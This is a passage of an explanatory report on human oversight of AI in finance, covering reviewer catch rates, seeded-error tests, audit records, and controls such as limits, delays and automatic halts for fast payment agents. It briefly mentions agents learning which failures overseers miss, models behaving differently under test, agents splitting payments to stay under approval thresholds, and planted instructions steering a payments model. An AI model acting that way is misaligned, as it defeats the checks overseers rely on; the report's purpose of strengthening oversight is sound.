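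A better screen would have started with an empty amount field and displayed the total in words. It could also have compared the entry with the $280 in the original payments and rejected it. Simple rules like these catch impossible amounts more reliably than a tired person does. They would also have helped when a Citi employee pasted an account number into the amount field and created a transfer of about $6 billion (The Washington Times, 2025, citing Bloomberg). Citi had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before.

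A second reviewer, like a second model, is most useful when their mistakes are independent of the first one's. In the invented authority, the first analyst misses 28 of the 140 errors in the flagged fields. If a second analyst catches 80% of those 28, about six remain. But if the second analyst sees the first one's approval, trusts it and catches only a quarter of them, 21 remain. The second analyst should therefore read the original page without seeing the first one's decision.

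### What the changes would cost

The table shows the estimated hours these measures would add to the 25 the authority already spends on flagged fields. All the figures are invented. The second reading covers only the five important fields in each report, which account for about 300 of the flagged fields.

| Measure | Assumption | Extra hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the value before seeing the machine's | 10 seconds for each of 1,500 fields | 4.2 |
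| Record the page and a reason for every decision | 10 seconds for each of 1,500 fields | 4.2 |
| Separate second reading | One minute for each of 300 fields | 5 |
| Practice without the tool | Three analysts, one 25-minute report each a month | 15 |

The total rises from 25 to about 53 hours, still less than a third of the time needed to check every field once. At the earlier cost of €2 a minute, the extra 28 hours cost about €3,400. If each uncaught error costs €500, the measures break even if the analysts catch seven more errors a year, which would raise their catch rate on flagged fields from 80% to 85%.

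## Testing whether the review works, and keeping the record

Whether these measures are worthwhile depends on the analysts' catch rate, which the invented authority has never measured. Most organisations would start with the override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, because their software can easily calculate it.

### Why the override rate proves little

Suppose an analyst reviews 10,000 fields, 200 of which are wrong, and changes 200 fields. Her override rate is 2%, the same as the machine's error rate. She may have corrected every error, or she may have missed them all and introduced 200 new ones, leaving 400 fields wrong.

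*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software testing, argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. But *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't prove good oversight.

To judge the analyst, the authority needs both her catch rate and her false-alarm rate. If these are 60% and 5%, she changes 120 of the 200 wrong fields and 490 of the 9,800 correct ones. Her override rate is 6.1%, and four in five of her changes are mistakes.

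A reviewer can catch every error by rejecting everything. Psychologists therefore combine the two rates in a measure of sensitivity, called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal distribution, or bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives about 0.25 for 60% and about −1.64 for 5%, so the analyst's d′ is about 1.9. A d′ of zero would mean she rejected correct and wrong fields at the same rate.

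The measure d′ helps to separate reviewers' skill at detecting errors from how readily they flag items. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives an example in which reviewers catch 50% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If they tolerated a false-alarm rate of 20%, they would catch 79%, but their d′ would stay the same.

A manager still needs to see both rates. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested language models as overseers, describes a 99% catch rate and a 58% false-alarm rate. That gives a d′ of about 2.1, higher than the analyst's, but an overseer with those rates would wrongly reject almost 5,700 of the authority's correct fields. The paper also checks whether the overseer names the actual error, which matters because an analyst can reject an entry for a misspelt name without noticing the misread sum next to it.

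### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure the catch rate is to place known errors, called seeded errors, in the reviewer's queue. The authority could take fields that two people have already verified, change 50 of them and mix them with the flagged fields. If the analysts find 30, their catch rate is 60%. With only 50 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 46% to 72%.

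The authority should also include fields it knows to be correct. If the analysts wrongly change ten of 200 such fields, the false-alarm rate is 5%, with an interval of about 3% to 9%. Gan and Gan calculate that, with 100 wrong and 100 correct cases, the standard error of the estimated d′ for the reviewers in their illustration would be about 0.25. Using 400 correct cases would reduce it to 0.16.

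The earlier comparison of review methods assumed that analysts catch 80% of the errors in flagged fields. At a catch rate of 60%, they remove 84 of the 140 errors in those fields and miss 56. With the 60 errors in unflagged fields, 116 remain instead of 88. Full review, with its assumed catch rate of 50%, would leave 100 and now looks better. The authority therefore has to test that 50% too, by seeding the full list. If the true rate for full review is below 42%, reviewing only the flagged fields still removes more errors.

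These totals leave out the errors that reviewers introduce. If every false alarm puts a wrong value on the dashboard, a 5% false-alarm rate adds 68 errors when analysts review only the flagged fields and 490 when they review every field. If both methods have the same false-alarm rate, full review leaves fewer errors only if analysts wrongly change fewer than about one in 500 correct fields.

*READY or Not* (2026) calculates how many of an AI agent's cases an organisation must send to people to reach a given reliability. The result can depend heavily on the assumed success rate of human review. Lowering that rate from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to people by 23 percentage points, to 76%. At 80%, every case went to a person in most of the 496 set-ups tested.

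### What airports have learned

Airports have used seeded errors for years. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. Many countries require it. At many European airports, screeners who find too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) cite earlier studies in which screeners found roughly 80–90% of the threats that software had added to X-ray images. At the European airport they studied, the figure was 88%. They had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and about a third showed a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats added to loose items in a tray, but only 8% for those added to a bag.

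If screeners can recognise fakes, the 88% overstates how many real weapons they would find. Worse, they may learn to look for flaws in the image instead of weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the system serves its purpose, because screeners found two thirds of the images realistic.

Planted items can also improve the search. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T that was present in only one display in ten. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in extra displays that contained a T and pointed it out afterwards. When there were two possible target letters, the benefit depended on how often each appeared in the extra displays.

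If the authority plants only misread units, its analysts will probably get better at catching unit errors but not at noticing a missing paragraph. Their measured catch rate may also be higher than it would be in a queue without planted errors. The authority could deal with this by planting a few varied errors throughout the year instead of holding one annual test.

### Making the test realistic

Researchers who test AI reviewers of scientific papers have had similar difficulties. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) used 100 planted errors, ten in each paper. The first set was so basic that AI models found the errors too easily, and making better ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. The authority could likewise test for omissions by removing from a summary the paragraph in which the auditor says the firm mixed customers' money with its own.

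*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test that used errors at three levels of severity. The researchers spread 12 errors over three copies of each paper, because real papers seldom contain so many, and kept a clean copy to count false alarms. In *Tampered ML* (2026), human reviewers compared an original experiment design with an altered one, side by side, and chose the sounder one. They then learned what the flaw was and judged whether it was fair and consequential. A colleague of the analysts could check planted errors in the same way before the authority uses them.

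Even a careful test measures only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. The authority should start with real mistakes from its own files and add new kinds as it discovers them.

Part of the test should be done without the software. Gan and Gan simulated an organisation with a very good automated checker. The organisation detected 99.3% of errors while the checker worked, but only 21.5% when the checker first failed, because staff had stopped practising. A test with the checker switched on would not have revealed this weakness. The simulation did not involve real reviewers.

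### Tests in banks and supervision

Supervisors already use planted data to test banks' software. UK Finance's *New data driven approach utilising supervisory technology will impact* explains that in 2022 the FCA began testing firms' automated sanctions screening with an invented dataset. According to A-Team Insight, some firms' systems raised no alert for names that were a single word, contained digits or were too long.

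These tests show whether the software raises an alert, but not whether an employee handles it correctly. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) found that poor alert handling had led firms to dismiss true matches. In one case, a retail bank returned a payment to someone who had just come under sanctions, when it should have frozen the money. The bank discovered the mistake only through a later monitoring alert.

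True matches are too rare to show how well staff at most firms would recognise one. Of the firms that used automated or repeat screening in 2024–25, 95% had found no true match among their clients since 2022. An analyst at such a firm may have correctly dismissed thousands of alerts without ever seeing one for a listed person, so a planted match may be the only practical test.

The FCA's *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) describes an artificial dataset with built-in money-laundering patterns that firms can use to test new detection tools. Banks could probably use similar cases to test their analysts. QA Financial reports that the FCA's programme for testing AI in live conditions counts human-in-the-loop arrangements as part of the system. Banks and supervisors don't seem to publish catch rates for their reviewers.

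### Cost and trust

One reason may be the effort involved. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare such tests with checklists. With a checklist, an auditor can quickly confirm that reviewers have had training and that the system has a stop button, but this doesn't show that the reviewers catch errors. Testing whether they do takes time and expertise, and the results may not apply after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest using a checklist first and testing where its results are unclear.

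The authority's test would be fairly cheap. If preparing each of the 50 errors takes ten minutes and reviewing each of the 250 test fields takes one minute, the test takes 12.5 hours. At the earlier cost of €2 a minute, that is €1,500, the same as three uncaught errors. Testing after every minor update would be excessive, because each test takes half as long as the authority spends reviewing its flagged fields. Testing a judgement such as "compliant" would cost more, because experts must first agree on the right answer.

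Analysts may also feel tricked, and lose trust in the authority, if they discover planted errors by accident, so the authority should tell them that it plants errors, but not where. It must also keep these errors from affecting real decisions. The software can store each correct value and restore it before the entry reaches the dashboard. A bank should plant errors in an invented applicant's file, because an error in a real application could delay or spoil someone's loan.

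### Comparing two reviewers

Two people who check the same fields separately can estimate how many real errors both missed. Suppose Anna finds 40 errors, Ben finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. Ben found 24 of Anna's 40, or 60%. If he also found 60% of all the errors, his 30 imply a total of 50:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

Together they found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different errors, so they probably missed about four. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many in the next catch are marked.

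The calculation assumes that Ben is no more likely to find an error that Anna found than one she missed. In practice he usually is, because some errors are easier to see than others. Suppose the reports also contain 20 omissions that neither of them could notice from the dashboard and the highlighted page. Their lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 50, but the true total would be 70. Reviewers with the same training, screen and habits miss many of the same errors, so the authority should treat 50 as a minimum.

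The estimate can also be too high. If Anna concentrates on dates and Ben on amounts, their lists overlap less, and with 20 shared errors instead of 24, the estimated total would be 60. Someone also has to confirm that every item on the lists is an error.

A language model could be one of the reviewers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* reports that different models caught surprisingly different errors. It adds that even a group of models may miss whole categories of error, which comparing the errors each model found would not reveal.

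### Comparing decisions with later outcomes

An organisation can also compare the outputs its reviewers accepted with what later proved true. EU banking law requires a version of this from banks that use their own credit ratings to calculate capital requirements. The rule, quoted in a question to the EBA, requires these banks to document each case in which a person overrides a rating and record who was responsible. They must then analyse how the loans whose ratings were overridden performed, both overall and for each person who overrode ratings.

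The bank that submitted the question explains how to use the results. Suppose a model estimates that 4% of a group of borrowers will default, and loan officers change the borrowers' ratings to imply a 2% default rate. If 3% default, the officers were right to be more optimistic than the model but went too far.

This rule covers only ratings that someone changed. To learn whether officers should have overruled the model more often, the bank also has to examine the ratings they accepted.

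*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record, for each defect in an AI's work, how serious it was and whether someone found it during review, after review or only once the work was in use. The authority could do the same, but its catch rate would look too high because many errors are never found. Suppose its analysts correct 84 errors in the flagged fields and miss 56, of which 21 are discovered within a year. The catch rate would appear to be 84 out of 105, or 80%, when it was actually 84 out of 140, or 60%.

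Inspections can reveal some of the other errors, provided the authority also visits a few randomly chosen firms with the "compliant" label.

### What the record must hold

The tests measure how reviewers perform in general, but a firm that complains wants to know what happened in its own case. The record must let someone who wasn't there reconstruct the decision, perhaps years later. The EU's 2006 banking rules set a good standard for this. Under *Minimum requirements for IRB Approach*, a bank's documentation had to let third parties understand a credit rating, repeat the process and judge whether the result was appropriate.

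The authority may be unable to repeat the process with a language model, because the vendor may have changed or withdrawn the model. The authority therefore has to save the output. The table shows what it could record for one field.

| What to keep | Example | What a later reader can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Source and version | The auditor's PDF as received on 3 March | Whether the document or the software was wrong |
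| Model version and instructions | The tool's February release and the prompt used | Whether an update caused the error |
| Output shown to the reviewer | "Customer money: £3.9 million", with its confidence score | What the analyst had to judge |
| Evidence opened | Page 14, including the whole table | Whether she could have noticed the error |
| Time spent | 50 seconds | Whether a proper check was possible |
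| Change made | £3.9 million to £4.2 million | What the review altered |
| Reason | "Tool used last year's column" | Why she changed it |
| Name and date | The analyst, 4 March, and anyone who later overruled her | Whom to ask |

The authority needs this record for accepted outputs as well. If it saves only changes, it can't show that anyone opened the report behind an unchanged figure. The analyst should give her reason at the time, because she may not remember it later.

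Recording the reviewer's name matters most when several people share the work. Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring process and found a risk that it would be unclear which of the two designated overseers was responsible for what. In finance, the FCA found poor audit trails and missing customer data when it reviewed firms' files on higher-risk customers.

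Different readers need different parts of the record. A court may want everything about one decision, while an examiner is more likely to look for patterns across thousands. A customer with a right to an explanation needs only the main reasons for the decision.

### Signs of a nominal review

*LAAF* (2026) distinguishes substantive review, in which a person questions the evidence, from ceremonial sign-off. It notes repeated warnings that review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or the output reads fluently.

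An examiner can start with the workload. Under the test in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), the number of outputs multiplied by the time each needs must not exceed the time reviewers have. If the authority's analysts spent four hours instead of 25 on the 1,500 flagged fields, they had less than ten seconds per field. The paper also cites evidence that patent examiners get less time per application after they are promoted, and that they then search less and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid.

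Other signs appear in the records:

- Reviewers almost never disagree with a tool that other checks show to be wrong fairly often.
- They approve outputs without opening the source.
- They give the same reason word for word in hundreds of cases.
- Many approvals come in the last minutes before a deadline.
- Planted errors pass through unnoticed.
- Records often lack the reason or the evidence.

Most of these signs can have innocent explanations. An experienced analyst may need only five seconds to compare a salary with a highlighted payslip, and hundreds of cases may really have the same reason. The examiner should read some of the cases before drawing a conclusion. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that the review works. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that people may not know how to object or may fear the consequences.

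### Logging and staff surveillance

A record of names, times and opened pages also lets managers watch their staff closely, which can damage the review the record is supposed to protect. If managers rank analysts by speed, the analysts will approve more and check less. Analysts given a minimum time may leave a page open while they do something else. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that a throughput metric should not hurt the careers of people who override the machine.

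Small tests can also be unfair to individuals. If the authority's three analysts share the 50 planted errors, each sees about 17. An analyst who finds ten has a catch rate of 59%, but the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 78%, which is too wide to justify a warning or a bonus. Airports can set a minimum catch rate for each screener because they project many more test images.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the analyst's name in each record but limit who can search by it. Leaving out the name would solve the privacy problem, but nobody could then ask her why she accepted a figure. EU banks also need names because they have to examine credit overrides by person. Managers would see the team's catch rate, while individual results would go to the analyst and whoever trains her. An investigator could look up a name after a complaint or a serious error.

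The authority can also collect less data about its staff. It needs to know that the analyst opened page 14 and spent 50 seconds on the field, but not what she typed or how she looked on a webcam. Staff should know what the system records, who can see it and when the authority deletes it.

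## Handling systems too fast or too numerous to review case by case

The invented authority's analysts can check flagged fields and plant test errors because its tool produces only 10,000 fields a year. An agent that takes 2,000 actions an hour reaches that number in five hours. Suppose a bank uses such an agent to pay its business customers' invoices. If a person needs one minute to check a payment, each hour of the agent's work takes 2,000 minutes to review, so the bank needs 34 reviewers working without breaks. If the agent runs day and night and each reviewer works 40 hours a week, the bank needs about 143 reviewers.

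The bank could instead put one person on the loop to monitor the agent. If that person takes ten minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent, about 333 payments go out in the meantime. A fault that affects only 5% of payments would affect about 17 of these, but it would also be harder to notice, so stopping the agent could easily take several hours.

### Who says that case-by-case review no longer suffices

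In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers. According to its February 2026 summary, participants said that agentic AI challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted risk management to rely more on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. These are the views of people from regulated firms, not the Bank's, and the speakers are unnamed because the meetings followed the Chatham House Rule.

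The AI Consortium is a group of industry and academic experts that the Bank of England and the FCA co-chair. In the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February, members noted that keeping a human in the loop may become "increasingly strained" as firms adopt agents and use them in markets. One member thought errors might become so numerous and varied that firms would have to monitor a system's components in real time, not just its outputs. The June minutes (2026) record an observation that firms rely widely on a human in the loop but that this may not be practical in all contexts. Both sets carry a disclaimer that members' views are not those of their employers, the Bank or the FCA.

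Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) presents the roundtables as part of an admission by regulators, although the remarks came from firms. Many of those firms would save money if regulators accepted fewer manual checks. That is a reason to be careful with their proposals, but the systems are still too fast or too numerous for people to review every case.

The clearest on-the-record statement comes from the Bank's deputy governor, who doubts that a person can realistically approve everything an agent does. In her June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) added that more sophisticated accountability frameworks may be needed. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* interprets this as a possible change of approach, after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing frameworks were enough. Her statement is narrower than the unnamed officials'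 criticism in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, because she doubts only that a person can approve every action, which leaves room for a person to approve some.

The Financial Stability Board's (FSB) published position is also milder. In June 2026 it consulted on 12 sound practices for financial institutions that use AI (FSB, 2026). Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists human oversight among them. But the FSB said that agents pose a distinct challenge to human oversight, according to CNA. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the FSB "strongly" encouraged boards to consider safeguards.

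Other authorities still want people involved at several points:

- The FCA's observations on good practice in October 2026 call for human oversight and for senior managers who are personally responsible for AI systems, according to Legal 500.
- Adrian (2026), in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, writes for the IMF that AI should augment supervisors' judgement, not replace it.
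- IMDA, the Singapore agency that regulates media and telecoms, wants organisations to define significant checkpoints in an agent's work, partly because automation bias grows as agents become more capable.
- A speaker from the Bank of England, quoted in Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services*, called its own approach "a copilot, not an autopilot", with a human "somewhere in the loop".

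The two groups disagree less than the headlines suggest, since hardly anyone is asking for a person to approve all 2,000 payments. It is harder to decide which payments a person should see before they go out, and requiring a human "somewhere in the loop" doesn't settle that.

### How overseeing an agent can wear out the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that hiring more reviewers wouldn't solve the problem, because overseeing agents makes people worse at it.

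Their argument begins with an agent that asks its user to approve one step after another. To judge a step, the user has to understand the agent's plan, what it has already done and what might follow, but this information arrives faster than anyone can read it. Users who keep approving such requests gradually stop paying attention, which is called approval fatigue. They also lose practice at the underlying task, a problem Bainbridge described in 1983.

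Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and use it to train later versions. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. An agent might also learn which failures its overseer is unlikely to notice. Approval rates would then rise even as the review got worse.

The paper is a review of other people's research. Its most relevant evidence on agents is that experienced software developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests. The paper also cites developers' accounts of losing concentration, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this measures how a payments officer performs after six months with an agent. The feedback loop is plausible,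 but Mitchell and colleagues describe it only as a potential one.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, whereas the user of an agent must authorise an action in the middle of a long plan. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that adapting is impossible. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues accept that these help, but note that a tired person may not read an explanation and that a wrong one can mislead.

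They would keep people in the loop but ask them for fewer, better-chosen approvals. For example, an agent could finish a logical unit of work and show all the changes together, after ordinary software has checked whatever requires no judgement. At the bank, a reviewer might compare one customer's payments for the day with last month's and concentrate on new suppliers and unusual amounts. The reviewer also shouldn't benefit from the payments going through.

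### Controls that don't need a person for every action

A bank can make some actions impossible. The Consortium's co-chairs asked in June about execution boundaries, which separate a language model's reasoning from the fixed software that carries out its actions. For example, if the model proposes a payment to a recipient who isn't on the customer's approved list, ordinary code refuses it. This stops a payment to a fraudster's account even if planted text has led the model to propose it, but it doesn't stop the agent from paying an approved supplier twice.

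Limits should apply to total payments as well as individual ones. If the agent may pay up to £1,000 at a time, 333 wrong payments in ten minutes could cost £333,000. If its payments normally average £200, the same number would total about £67,000. A cap of £100,000 for any ten minutes would therefore limit the loss without interrupting most ordinary work.

Payments above £1,000 can go to a person for approval. If these make up 3% of 2,000 payments an hour, one reviewer could handle all 60 at one minute each, though two taking turns would be safer. The reviewer can catch a large wrong payment but never sees the small ones. An agent could also split an £1,800 invoice into two £900 payments, so the threshold should apply to the total a recipient receives within a few days. The Business Times points out that agents act much faster than people change the rules that govern them. A threshold set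 for office supplies may be far too high once the bank lets the same agent issue refunds.

A delay before an irreversible step makes a human watcher more useful. If the bank holds each payment for 30 minutes, about 1,000 are waiting at any time. A person who takes ten minutes to notice a fault can cancel all 333 payments that the agent prepared in that period. The delay gives that person the practical ability to intervene that the OCC looks for in a human on the loop. But it only helps if somebody notices the fault before the payments are released, and it doesn't help with a card payment at a till or a trade at a price that lasts less than a second.

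An automatic halt can stop the agent before anyone notices a fault. A rule might trigger one if the agent pays the same account three times within a minute or if its payments suddenly double. A halt after one minute lets about 33 payments through instead of 333. Such halts work best against sudden, conspicuous faults and could miss an agent that gets one invoice in 100 wrong all year. The February Bank of England minutes mention predefined circuit breakers as a suitable control for some higher-risk systems.

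Stopping a system can also do harm. In February some Consortium members gave the example of a kill switch that also impedes payments across the financial system. At the invented bank, a halt on the last day of the month could leave suppliers without money for wages. A narrower halt would block only new recipients or unusually large amounts, while older software handled regular payments. The bank also needs to decide in advance who may restart the agent, and to keep enough staff who know how to make payments without it.

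A firm's own halt may not help if many firms' agents make the same move together, because each sale might be within its firm's limits while all the sales together cause a crash. In November 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, considered this possibility and, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), warned that autonomous AI could amplify volatility and liquidity pressures. Breeden has therefore raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market. The Bank is also working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on experimental simulations to learn which design features could make agents herd. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank's staff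 blog, suggests that financial infrastructure could provide reversible chokepoints for controlling agents.

Testing before release can find errors before they cause harm. Consortium members suggested wargaming, in which testers try to anticipate bad outcomes and see how a system responds to unexpected data. For the payments agent, they might submit duplicate invoices, a supplier with a changed bank account, and a PDF with hidden instructions. But Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and that thorough testing would cost more than most organisations can afford. Breeden also cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. Consortium members noted that vendors may change a model at short notice, so a test in March may reveal little about how the agent behaves in June.

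After release, the bank continues aggregate monitoring. It can track the number of duplicate payments, returned payments and complaints, and have a person check a random sample. This monitoring finds persistent faults, but slowly. Suppose the person checks 1% of payments, or 20 an hour, and catches 80% of the errors among them. If a fault affects 5% of payments, each check has a 4% chance of revealing it. Finding the fault therefore takes an average of 25 checks, or 75 minutes, by which time the agent has made 2,500 payments and got about 125 wrong.

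Some errors are visible only when someone compares several firms. The Bank of England's June minutes describe such errors spreading gradually across firms. Members suggested more standardised reporting of AI incidents. According to Legal 500, the FCA has since confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses.

When a mistake happens despite these controls, a manager is still accountable, in most cases for the process rather than for the single payment. The FCA's Jessica Rusu said in December 2025 that the regulator would use the senior managers regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving AI agents, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). The table applies this to the invented bank.

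| Control | Errors it stops | Errors it lets through | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on permitted actions | Payments to unapproved accounts or above a set total | A wrong payment within the limits | The manager who set the limits |
| Approval above a threshold | Large errors that the reviewer recognises | Small errors, however many | The reviewer for what she approved; the manager for the threshold |
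| Delay before an irreversible step | Faults that somebody notices in time | Faults that emerge later | The manager who chose the delay and staffed the monitoring |
| Automatic halt | Sudden, conspicuous faults | Slow or occasional errors | The manager who chose the trigger; whoever restarts the agent |
| Testing before release | Failures that the testers thought of | New situations and later updates | The person who approved the release |
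| Aggregate monitoring | Further errors from a persistent fault | Errors made before anyone detects it | The manager who receives the figures and can act on them |

### Singapore's runtime framework

In July 2026, Singapore's MAS, with financial institutions and technology companies, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a proposal for combining several of these controls. "Runtime" means while the agent is working. Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that SAFR was proposed because agents increasingly act too fast for people to intervene in practice.

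SAFR places a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and its execution, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Every action needs a declaration, an authorisation and an assessment before it takes effect, and the institution keeps records so it can review what happened and put it right. Fintech News Singapore adds that the framework covers when to trigger human review. It is meant for agents that can act by themselves, for example by starting payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications.

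At the invented bank, the agent would declare a planned payment of £700 to a supplier. The checkpoint would compare the payment with the customer's instructions and the bank's limits, then either let it through or send it to a person. The person would see only these exceptions, and the record would show which rule had allowed each of the other payments.

A checkpoint of this kind still depends on what the agent declares. In the earlier example of a misread footnote, 450 became 4,502. If the customer's limit is £5,000, a checkpoint that checks only the declared amount would authorise the payment. To catch the error, the checkpoint would have to reread the invoice or compare the amount with the original order.

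SAFR is also only a proposal. Baker McKenzie notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it doesn't indicate what future guidance will contain. A bank in Singapore can ignore SAFR without departing from MAS guidance, although the checkpoint may be a convenient way to show who authorised what.

### When the reviewer is another model

A second model can read all 2,000 payments an hour, so it seems an obvious replacement for the 34 reviewers. In May 2026 IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, issued a toolkit for supervising AI, which Regulation Tomorrow (2026) describes as non-binding. According to Shaping Tomorrow, the toolkit notes that some IOSCO members are experimenting with AI that oversees other AI, and that concern about control and accountability is growing.

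As in the earlier example of the garbled scan, a second model may confirm the first one's mistakes. Suppose each model is wrong in 2% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of cases, or less than one payment an hour. If the second model shares half of the first one's errors, both are wrong in 1% of cases, or 20 payments an hour.

Recent tests suggest that models share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language models that judge other systems' answers. Among ten judges, the average correlation between the errors of any two was 0.21, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean that they always erred together. The ten judges therefore provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones:

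10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

The correlation was even stronger among the highly accurate frontier models in the study, including models from different companies. Buying the second model from another vendor therefore does not guarantee independence.

If the bank's two models had a correlation of 0.21, both would be wrong in about 0.45% of cases:

0.02² + 0.21 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.0045

That is 11 times the figure for independent errors but less than half of the 1% in the pessimistic example. The bank shouldn't use 0.21 as its own estimate, because the correlation for invoices may be quite different.

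Having several models vote doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct models were often outvoted. Some of the agreement on wrong answers is chance, because multiple-choice questions offer only a few of them. Models reading an invoice could disagree in more ways.

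A different type of model may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models at grading work against set criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the errors that one decision model had made with high confidence. Some of the overlap may reflect disagreement among the people who supplied the correct grades, which the data could not separate from model errors.

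The direction of a reviewer's errors also matters. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges. For the three best, roughly 60–65% of errors were acceptances of a wrong answer, and the rest were rejections of a right one. A reviewer that leans towards acceptance is convenient for a bank that wants fast payments, but it lets through errors that the review is meant to catch.

A second model can still be useful. If it shares half of the first model's errors, it catches the other half, which is the rate the earlier comparison assumed for people who check everything. It would also reject about 20 correct payments an hour, so a person would have about 40 disagreements to settle, which would take about 40 minutes. She would not see the 20 wrong payments that both models accept.

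The bank can estimate the overlap by giving the second model the first one's known errors and counting how many it accepts. It can reduce the overlap by giving the second model different evidence, such as the purchase order instead of the invoice, just as HMRC's wage records showed what its travel records could not. A person should also check a random sample of the payments on which the models agree. If half of the errors are shared, about 1% of those payments are wrong, so a sample of 300 would contain about three errors on average.
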